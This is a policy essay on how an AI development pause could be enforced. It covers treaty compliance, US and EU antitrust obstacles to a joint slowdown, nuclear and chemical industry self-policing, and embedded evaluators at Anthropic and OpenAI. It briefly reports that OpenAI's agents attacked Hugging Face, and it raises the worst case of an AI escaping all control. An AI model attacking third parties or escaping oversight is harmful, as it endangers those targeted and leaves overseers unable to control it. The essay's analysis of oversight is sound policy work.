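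The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A member could complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The United States was also unlikely to respond in kind, because it had abandoned its own biological weapons in 1969 and had little wish to restart. The penalty for Soviet cheating was therefore close to zero, so almost any gain made it worthwhile. Fear may also have contributed. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too.

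Each government wants AI and would quickly resume developing it if the other cheated on a pause, so reciprocity should matter more than it did with germ weapons.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, did much better. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and by June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors visited each other's bases, and each side stationed a permanent team at one of the other's missile plants. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later concluded that Russia had begun flight-testing a banned cruise missile by 2008. It made the accusation public in 2014, restricted exports to two Russian companies in 2017 and left the treaty in August 2019. Russia denied the violation and accused the United States of violating the treaty.

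The alleged cheating began after the inspectors had left, but their departure may not fully explain it, because Russia's interests had changed too. By 2007 President Vladimir Putin was complaining that other countries were building the missiles Russia had given up, so Russia had more to gain from cheating. Missiles are also easier to count than AI experiments. The treaty's end is the more worrying precedent for AI, because Washington took five years to move from a public accusation to withdrawal, while the follower in Gan's scenario needs 8.6 months of cheating to reach the leader's frozen level.

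Amodei's plan for states also relies on self-enforcement. He proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and benefits and deny them to outsiders, with each nation keeping full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would exclude members that broke the rules, which could deter a small ally that depends on its chips. China already faces export controls, so it has less to lose, although an offer to relax them could serve as a reward.

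### Enforcers who would rather not

The contrast between companies and states assumes that governments want to punish their own companies, and in 2026 the US government often did not. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes an executive order of December 2025 that set up a federal task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. In February the White House told a Utah legislative leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from large developers. The bill then died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The White House's accord with the companies is voluntary.

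The Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's models in hours but was much slower with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company suspected of helping to get restricted Nvidia chips into China. Its agents investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its export blacklist only on 23 November 2026, after a public scandal. A spokesman said the Commerce Department had followed proper procedure.

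Governments also have a financial reason to hesitate. Bonta sued OpenAI even though AI-related venture capital helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus. Companies in the state attracted $366 billion of this investment in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

His suit is the best answer to the objection. Several bodies could enforce American companies' promises, including state attorneys general, Congress and the European Commission, and one can act when another refuses. Voters can also replace reluctant officials. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, to leave stricter state laws in place and add audits for recursive self-improvement. The bill is not yet law, and a president who regards the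 companies as national champions against China could veto it or enforce it weakly. Companies would then have little more to fear from breaking a promise than states do.

### Why states often keep their word

The opposite objection is that anarchy is less lawless than it sounds. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states mostly keep their treaties because governments negotiate agreements that suit them, following an established rule saves effort, and officials feel bound by what they have signed. They attributed most failures to vague wording, a lack of capacity or the time that change takes, and argued that consultation and technical help work better than sanctions in these cases.

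George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states may comply so often because the treaties are easy to keep. They measure a treaty's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. A shallow treaty needs little enforcement because nobody gains much by breaking it. A deeper one increases both the benefits of cooperation and the temptation to cheat, so it needs heavier punishment. High compliance with shallow treaties is therefore weak evidence of how well states would comply with a deep one.

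On this measure the US–China hotline for AI incidents is shallow, so even years of compliance with it would not show that the two governments would keep to a pause. A pause near the self-improvement threshold would be about as deep as an agreement can get, because each side would have to give up the technology it most wants while its rival might be close to acquiring it.

Chayes and Chayes's point about unintended violations also applies to AI. A government might fail to notice that one of its companies had crossed an agreed limit, or might read a vague definition of capability research differently from its rival. If the rival treated every such lapse as cheating and resumed work, an honest mistake could end the agreement, but if it waited for consultations and the violation was deliberate, it could lose its chance to respond. Telling mistakes from cheating requires inspectors with access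 to the work itself. The INF Treaty provided for such inspections for 13 years, while the Biological Weapons Convention never has.

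## Antitrust law and agreements among AI companies to slow down

Companies have courts that could enforce a promise to slow down, but US antitrust law, which protects competition between businesses, may forbid them to make it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Almost any contract restrains someone's trade a little, so courts strike down only unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two main ways.

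Courts usually judge agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the good an agreement does for competition against the harm. But agreements between competitors that nearly always hurt customers, such as fixing prices or dividing up markets, are per se illegal, meaning a court condemns them without hearing the reasons for them. Output restrictions are normally per se illegal too. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) defines them as agreements between competitors to limit the production, development or availability of products, which fairly describes a joint pause.

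To customers, a safety pause and a cartel can look alike. AI companies that only wanted to save money could agree to train new models less often while charging the same for subscriptions. In Gan's example, 0.6 of the 1.5 that each side gains by pausing together is saved development cost. The example concerns countries, but if companies made the agreement, a judge might see that saving as ordinary cartel profit.

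The US government has previously challenged agreements to slow innovation. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled within the year.

A court might still decline to apply the per se rule to an AI pause. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about limits on televised college football, the Supreme Court said that output restrictions are ordinarily illegal per se, but it used the rule of reason because sports leagues cannot exist without some agreed restraints. The National Collegiate Athletic Association, which had imposed the limits, still lost. Judges also hesitate to apply the per se rule to arrangements they have little experience with, such as a verified pause in AI development.

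### Why a safety defence may fail

A pause might be unlawful even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a code of ethics that forbade engineers to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work that endangered the public. Without deciding whether this was true, the Court held that Congress had already chosen competition and that the argument was a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act.

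After that decision, a company can defend an agreement by showing that it makes competition work better, for example because a shared safety test gives customers useful information about rival products. The company probably cannot argue that competition is too dangerous and should slow down, which is the main argument for pausing AI.

Felstead sees some merit in treating frontier AI differently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. But a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, so the companies would have to rely mostly on the scale of the danger to justify different treatment.

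The legal consequences of losing an antitrust case would make any company's lawyers cautious. Private plaintiffs who win receive three times their loss, and each member of the conspiracy is liable for the whole amount. Suppose 20 million subscribers pay $240 a year each, and a court finds that a pause cut the value of their subscriptions by 5%. Their loss would be $240 million, so they could collect $720 million, which is 240 times the largest fine for a single violation under the state AI laws. The Justice Department can also bring criminal charges under the Sherman Act, which allows prison terms of up to ten years, but it usually reserves them for secret price-fixing and similar schemes.

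### Four designs for a pause

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models. Work would resume once the developers had investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assesses how antitrust law would treat each.

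| Design | What the companies promise | Antitrust exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though the public may press them to stop | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with one another to commission tests, report failures and stop | High, as a likely per se violation |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one outside auditor, who tells all of them when to stop | Uncertain, with an argument for the rule of reason |
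| Pausing requirement | Nothing to one another, because a law orders them to stop | None for obeying the law |

A company that pauses on its own does not violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which applies only to agreements. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that competitors do not violate Section 1 merely by behaving alike. Irving's one-sided pause would therefore be lawful, as would Anthropic's delay of its next model if Anthropic decided on it alone.

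A conditional pledge is riskier because if a rival publicly accepted the one Anthropic made in June and both companies stopped, plaintiffs could call the exchange an agreement. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. The FTC alleged that Valassis had used a public call with analysts to invite its only major rival to end a price war, but did not claim that the rival had accepted.

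Under the mutual auditor design, one company's failed test would halt another company's work, so Felstead thinks the contracts could function as a joint restraint. A court might also infer that each company signed only because the others did. The companies' best answer would be that the auditor is independent and applies objective tests without discretion.

### Why an effective pause is easy to prove

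Felstead points out that an effective pause needs firm commitments, notice of failed tests, verification and consequences for cheating, each of which helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. In the formula from the first section, notice and verification raise the detection probability, and consequences raise the penalty. Executives could rely on a vague, unwritten understanding instead, but they would then have little reason to trust one another.

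Antitrust law also directly weakens the penalty for cheating. Courts generally refuse to enforce agreements that violate the Sherman Act, so a company whose rival cheated could not sue for breach. If it complained in public, it would supply evidence against itself. In the earlier example, with a prize of 100 and a penalty of 25, the required chance of detection was 80%. If 20 of the 25 came from a damages clause that a court would not enforce, the penalty would drop to 5 and the required chance of detection would rise to 100/105, or about 95%.

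Companies could get part of the way to a coordinated slowdown by acting separately. Holland & Knight, a law firm, notes that a company can admit embedded evaluators without coordinating with competitors. If the evaluators published what they found, each company could see whether its rivals had stopped without exchanging promises. A company could also write a pause into its own safety framework, which California would then enforce.

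This arrangement would reduce the fear that others are secretly continuing. It would do less to curb greed, because the state's fines are small. And if the companies negotiated matching frameworks, they would again have an agreement.

### Lawful routes and their limits

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some research partnerships between competitors. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason, and partners who notify the government in advance face actual instead of triple damages. Felstead expects joint safety tests and shared benchmarks to qualify. A pause probably would not, because the act excludes agreements that restrict the provision of products. It also excludes most limits on a partner's other research and development, and a halt to training fits that exclusion even more closely. Felstead proposes amending the act to cover pauses that respond to defined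 dangers, provided the process is transparent, time-limited and open to review.

A business review letter is a faster route and requires no new law. Companies describe a specific plan to the Justice Department, which tells them whether it currently intends to challenge that plan. The letter covers only the department's intentions, so private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can still sue, and a later administration can take a different position.

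Agency guidance applies to a whole industry but has the same weakness. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law, and a 2015 statute exempted such sharing. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the 2014 statement covers technical material such as threat signatures and defensive measures. It is therefore a good model for AI companies that want to warn one another about a dangerous flaw, but it does not settle whether they may coordinate how fast they develop models or when they release them.

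A pause among frontier AI companies fits poorly within the usual antitrust safe harbours, which are conditions under which a company can expect not to face a challenge. For example, the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission had guidelines, withdrawn in December 2024, that protected research collaborations if at least three other independent research efforts remained. A pause would need to include every capable developer, since any left outside could take the lead.

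The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closer to what a pause requires. Section 708 lets the president arrange voluntary agreements among competitors when there may be a direct threat to national defence. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims, including private lawsuits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let suppliers coordinate on masks and other medical equipment during the pandemic.

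A pause would stretch the purpose of that law, since the 2020 agreement was meant to increase supplies. An agreement to pause would be voluntary, so a company could refuse to join, or could leave when the pause became costly. It would also need an administration willing to oversee it. In December the Justice Department said it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI, as Smalley (2026) reported in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*.

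Informal approval from the White House does not give companies antitrust immunity. In the 1930s, oil companies bought surplus petrol to support its price, and later argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940) that tacit approval gave them no immunity, because Congress had set out a procedure for obtaining immunity. The White House accord of September 2026 would therefore not protect signatories that also agreed among themselves to slow down.

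A statute requiring the pause removes the antitrust problem most completely. A company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors, so a law imposing Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day waiting period would raise no Section 1 problem. Congress could also add serious penalties and cover companies that had made no commitment to pause.

A state legislature could act too. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court let California limit raisin sales because the state itself had imposed the limit. But Congress could override a state's AI law, and it is slow to pass its own. In June, Felstead saw no sign that a federal pause statute was imminent. The revised FRONTIER Act would require audits but not a pause.

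### The dispute over a waiver in 2026

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate between companies or to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), Altman replied that the companies need not wait for an exemption before starting work. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

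Amodei and Altman may have been talking about different things. Companies can discuss a security flaw with little legal risk, but agreeing to limit training is legally dangerous. The industry's request also grew broader. By 7 October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

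On 18 September, six days after the essay, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They proposed a class action on behalf of all paid subscribers to those services nationwide. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs date most of the alleged coordination to 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which employees of leading AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

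The plaintiffs argue that a joint slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking the government for regulation. Their challenge therefore applies to the two designs in which companies bind themselves, but not to voluntary pausing or a legal requirement.

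The plaintiffs will probably find it hardest to prove an agreement. Praising an essay does not commit a company to training fewer models, and Google and OpenAI both released new models within about two months of the essay. Those releases also make it harder to show that subscribers lost anything. The July statement helps the plaintiffs more, because courts look for behaviour that would make no sense for a company acting alone. If employees say that it would be against any company's interest to slow down by itself, a simultaneous slowdown looks less like a coincidence.

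The case was still at a procedural stage in mid-November. SpaceXAI had tried to separate itself from the other defendants and move its dispute to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let the company split off (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision did not address whether the alleged agreement existed or was illegal.

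Antitrust officials from both parties were skeptical of an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He called this a personal opinion, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, argued that existing law was enough to deal with dangerous products and that AI companies were not exempt from it.

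Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said on 17 September that the administration was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance for AI, and that any frontier company with a concern could have a meeting. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that no company had yet asked for one. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under Biden, said that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

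Kanter's argument is convincing for threat warnings and joint tests, but it does not show that companies may agree to slow down. In Mondaq's interpretation, he distinguishes lawful sharing of threats from an exemption that could shelter cartel-like conduct. The officials' shared view that existing law is adequate therefore does little to reassure a company that wants a binding pause. Even a favorable statement from Woodward would not have stopped the subscribers from suing.

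In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether AI companies that slow new capabilities for safety need special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. Several suggested business review letters. One contributor wanted guidance because *Professional Engineers* may have made it impossible to weigh safety benefits against lost competition. Guidance would tell companies what the agencies intend, but it could not change the Supreme Court's decision. The published answers are anonymous, so they are better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of how a court would rule.

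### Whether an exemption would protect the leaders

Ferguson objects to the combination of requests for regulation and an antitrust exemption. Regulation can make it more expensive for new companies to enter the market, and an exemption can let existing ones stop competing hard with each other. Together, they could protect the current leaders from both new and existing rivals. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, wrote that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Some lawmakers have also asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

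One reply is that a pause is an odd way to protect a lead, because smaller companies have time to catch up if only the leaders stop improving their models. Ferguson himself said in August that competition among model developers was "pretty ferocious" and that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). If he is right, the leaders would struggle to keep newcomers out, but customers would also have more to lose from a slowdown because they currently benefit from that competition.

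This reply becomes weaker if the law stops anyone else from reaching the frontier, because smaller companies could then close the gap but not overtake the leaders, which would help the leaders keep their customers. The details of an exemption therefore matter more than the motives of the people asking for it. An exemption would be hard to abuse if it covered only a defined pause, excluded agreements on prices and customers, expired on a fixed date and let an official decide when the pause began and ended. If the companies chose when to slow down and for how long, Ferguson's suspicion would be reasonable. Felstead also rejects a general exemption and wants conditions that prevent ordinary collusion.

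Another reply is that companies may not need an antitrust waiver for most safety work, the main exception being a mutual pause. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes give them more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggests. Felstead agrees that most safety collaboration would probably survive an antitrust challenge, but thinks legal uncertainty still deters companies from trying.

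### European law and agreements between governments

European companies and American companies selling in Europe face a similar ban. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, including limits on production or technical development. It allows exceptions for agreements that promote technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, as long as the restrictions are indispensable and leave enough competition. These exceptions give companies a more explicit basis for a safety argument than US law does, though they would have to show that consumers benefit, not only the public at large. The EU's exemption for joint research does not help much, because it is meant to encourage companies to develop technology together.

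AI companies that agree to slow down could be fined under EU competition law even if they don't fix prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal requirement, although the carmakers had not fixed prices. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the cartel. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking competition law, compared with 3% for breaking the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so a company could face a larger fine for agreeing to slow down than for breaking those rules.

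Antitrust law does not stop governments such as the United States and China from publishing an agreement to cap training runs, inspect data centres and punish violations. OPEC members have openly set oil production limits for decades. When an American union sued them for price-fixing, US courts dismissed the case, and the appeals court explained in 1981 that judges should not rule on the official acts of foreign states.

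A US–China agreement could also solve the companies' antitrust problem in the United States. If Congress wrote the agreement's limits into law, OpenAI and Anthropic would be obeying a statute instead of making a deal with each other. But governments don't necessarily have a reason to comply with an agreement just because they can legally make one. OPEC members can set quotas publicly and monitor one another's output fairly well, yet they have often pumped more oil than they promised.

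## Industries that policed themselves: nuclear power, chemicals and AI

Antitrust law makes a joint pause risky, but it leaves companies fairly free to set safety standards together and to inspect one another. In industry self-regulation, companies write rules for their own conduct and check compliance themselves. The rules constrain a company only if breaking them would hurt it more than following them. After serious accidents, the American nuclear power industry set up such an arrangement in 1979 and the chemical industry did so in 1988, with very different results.

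### How nuclear operators police one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident caused no detectable deaths, but it put the future of every nuclear utility in doubt. By December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund themselves. They gave it ample authority to press individual members for change, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator.

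Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how the institute works. Every two years or so, a team that includes experienced staff on loan from other utilities spends about two weeks at a plant and compares its work with INPO's performance objectives. The team briefs the utility's chief executive in person, and the utility must respond to the criticisms with a plan, which later inspectors check. INPO also gives the plant a score, now from one (the best) to four. It never publishes the scores, but in Rees's account its president showed them, with names attached, to all the chief executives at their annual conference.

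A poor score also costs money. James Ellis, a retired admiral who ran INPO, names insurance rates and industry pressure among the ways it holds plants to account. A mutual insurer covers every US nuclear plant, and the nuclear blogger Jack Devanney, a harsh critic of the NRC, writes that a plant outside INPO would find insurance nearly impossible to get. Under the Price-Anderson Act, utilities must also contribute to a common fund if claims from an accident at any US reactor exceed its operator's own insurance. The maximum contribution is now more than $150 million per reactor, so a company with ten reactors could owe over $1.5 billion for another company's mistake.

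Even though an accident at one utility hurts them all, a single utility can still gain by being careless. Suppose skipping maintenance saves one utility $10 million but adds a 1% chance of an accident that would cost each utility $500 million. Its own expected loss is $5 million, so it gains by skipping the work. In an industry of 50 utilities, the other 49 together face an expected loss of $245 million, which gives them a strong reason to pay for inspectors and put pressure on the careless one.

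INPO's pressure sometimes worked only when the regulator also acted. The NRC licenses and inspects plants and fines companies, according to a 1991 report by GAO, the auditing arm of Congress. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the utility's board, and its two top executives soon left.

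The NRC was often lenient. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the Washington watchdog group POGO, reports that the NRC closed 33 of 62 high-priority safety issues since 1984 without requiring any improvement. At Peach Bottom, though, the NRC's power to close a plant brought changes that years of private criticism had not. A backup regulator can apparently be lenient most of the time and still be effective if companies believe it will act in a bad case.

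US reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% by the late 2000s. Utility officials give the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) much of the credit, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Running time is a better measure of reliability than of safety, and longer intervals between refuelling also raised it. Still, the figures show that INPO seldom asked its members to give up income, because a well-run plant sold more electricity. AI companies that paused would give up income, so they would be more tempted to cheat even if they had their own version of INPO.

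### Responsible Care and the company that does nothing

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body, adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on pollution prevention, process safety, emergency planning and other matters. Each company assessed its own progress and reported it to the association. The association sent no inspectors and, through the 1990s, expelled no member for breaking the codes.

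Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They took the toxic emissions that several thousand US plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was, and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from its size and line of business. Companies that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved no faster than non-members, and there were signs that they improved more slowly.

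Any company could therefore share the programme's reputation without following its codes. The penalty L in the first section's formula was close to zero, so almost any saving made ignoring the codes worthwhile. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programmes in 2003 and found that a forestry programme with a record of expelling members attracted cleaner companies than average.

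Later research found a worse effect on pollution but a better one on accidents. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) adjusted for the kinds of company that joined and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% between 1988 and 2001. In a companion study, they estimated that membership cut accidents by more than two thirds. This is probably because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and frightens its neighbours, while slightly higher emissions cost it almost nothing. Companies seem to have followed the codes where doing so was already in their financial interest.

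In the mid-2000s the association, by then the American Chemistry Council, began requiring members to have outside auditors certify their management systems instead of relying on self-assessment. The two pollution studies end before the change, so they cannot show whether certification worked. Certification is also limited because the auditors check whether a company has sound procedures and follows them, and a company can do both without cutting its emissions much.

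### How the AI industry scores

Four conditions separate the nuclear scheme from the chemical one, and the AI industry clearly meets only one of them:

| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care before certification | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's accident hurts all | Yes, through a common fund and a common regulator | Partly, through reputation | Partly |
| Few members | A few dozen utilities, and every US plant | Well over 100 companies, with many outside | About five leading US companies, with Chinese developers outside |
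| Real sanctions | Insurance costs and pressure on executives | None used | None |
| Regulator behind the scheme | Can close a plant | Enforced pollution law, not the codes | No power to license training |

The US AI companies are few enough to watch one another, which is their main advantage over the chemical industry. Whether an accident at one company would hurt the others is harder to judge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents set off a wave of admissions of similar incidents, so the embarrassment spread, but California sued only OpenAI. AI customers can switch to a rival in minutes, whereas most households in 1979 could buy electricity from only one utility. If an accident sends customers to the offender's competitors, those competitors have much less reason to prevent it.

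In the worst case, an AI would escape all control, every company would share the same fate, and the industry could not learn from the accident. Three Mile Island frightened the utilities into action without killing anyone, and the Hugging Face attack may have had a little of the same effect. The attack took place in July, companies promised in September to admit outside evaluators, and the first evaluators started work in October.

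The AI industry's oldest joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, does much less than INPO. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes recommended safety practices and funds research, and its members have agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats, much as INPO's members exchange experience. Unlike INPO, it does not send teams to inspect and rate its members or show executives the scores at an annual conference.

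### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators are closer to a visiting team. In September Amodei promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to outsiders who would verify that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess models and how the company trains them. He called this access the key step in making any promise about pacing verifiable.

Anthropic has delivered a good part of that. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to them. Other evaluators get less.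 The biosecurity group SecureBio, which is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

The main difficulty appeared in the first report under these terms, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report gave METR's overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, in order to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Nuclear utilities rarely faced this problem because they served separate regions, so one lost little by teaching another how to run a reactor.

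An inspection can work even when its results are kept from the public. INPO keeps its scores private, but a nuclear plant's peers see them and its insurer can act on them. At Anthropic, by contrast, only the company and an evaluator it chose have the complete evidence. Redactions might matter less for a pause, because rivals would mainly want to know whether training had stopped, and an evaluator could tell them that without revealing any methods.

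OpenAI's terms are tighter. Altman promised on 12 September to match Anthropic, and on 16 November OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project with access to a handful of models, which Transluce calls "not comparable" to an employee's access. OpenAI approves the staff and may ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that exist only inside the company, which would include any model trained in secret violation of a pause. It will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them, but rivals would not see them.

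Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the limits on its work, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Head Topics) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the team, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, complains in the same article that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

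METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is narrower than METR had proposed (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). Goodfire will report its findings mainly to OpenAI's researchers, which makes its work look more like consultancy than inspection. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors, because OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's promise.

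The French site Clubic reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect. Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank examiners are there only because the government requires them. He expects evaluators who sit beside much better-paid staff to end up applying for jobs with the company, and he compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

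Capture is a real risk, but the nuclear case shows that it is not inevitable. INPO gets its money and many of its inspectors from the companies it inspects. However, those companies can't easily dismiss INPO, because they would lose their insurance and have to face the NRC without it. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, can end their evaluators' access and lose only some reputation. Amodei's proposed legislation would remove that option by making embedded evaluators compulsory.

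### The White House Accord and a planned standards body

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 asks for less than Amodei's pledge. Its six signatories set out four layers of control on a single page: each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

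In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks judges the accord by that committee's rules. By law, the committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord's signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls, and the official finds the word "will" only in their promise to keep meeting. He slightly understates the text, because The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a further line that the companies "are committed to doing this", but nobody has the power to enforce that commitment.

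The signatories also let each company choose its own auditor and test methods, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as intended, so a company could pass while training stronger models as fast as it liked, just as a chemical company could have its procedures certified while its emissions stayed high.

The accord may still have had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing the November assessments. Mowshowitz notes that the announcement did not mention Altman's stronger promise, and suspects the company of retreating to the easier one. A weak common standard can do harm by giving a company a respectable reason to drop its own stricter commitment.

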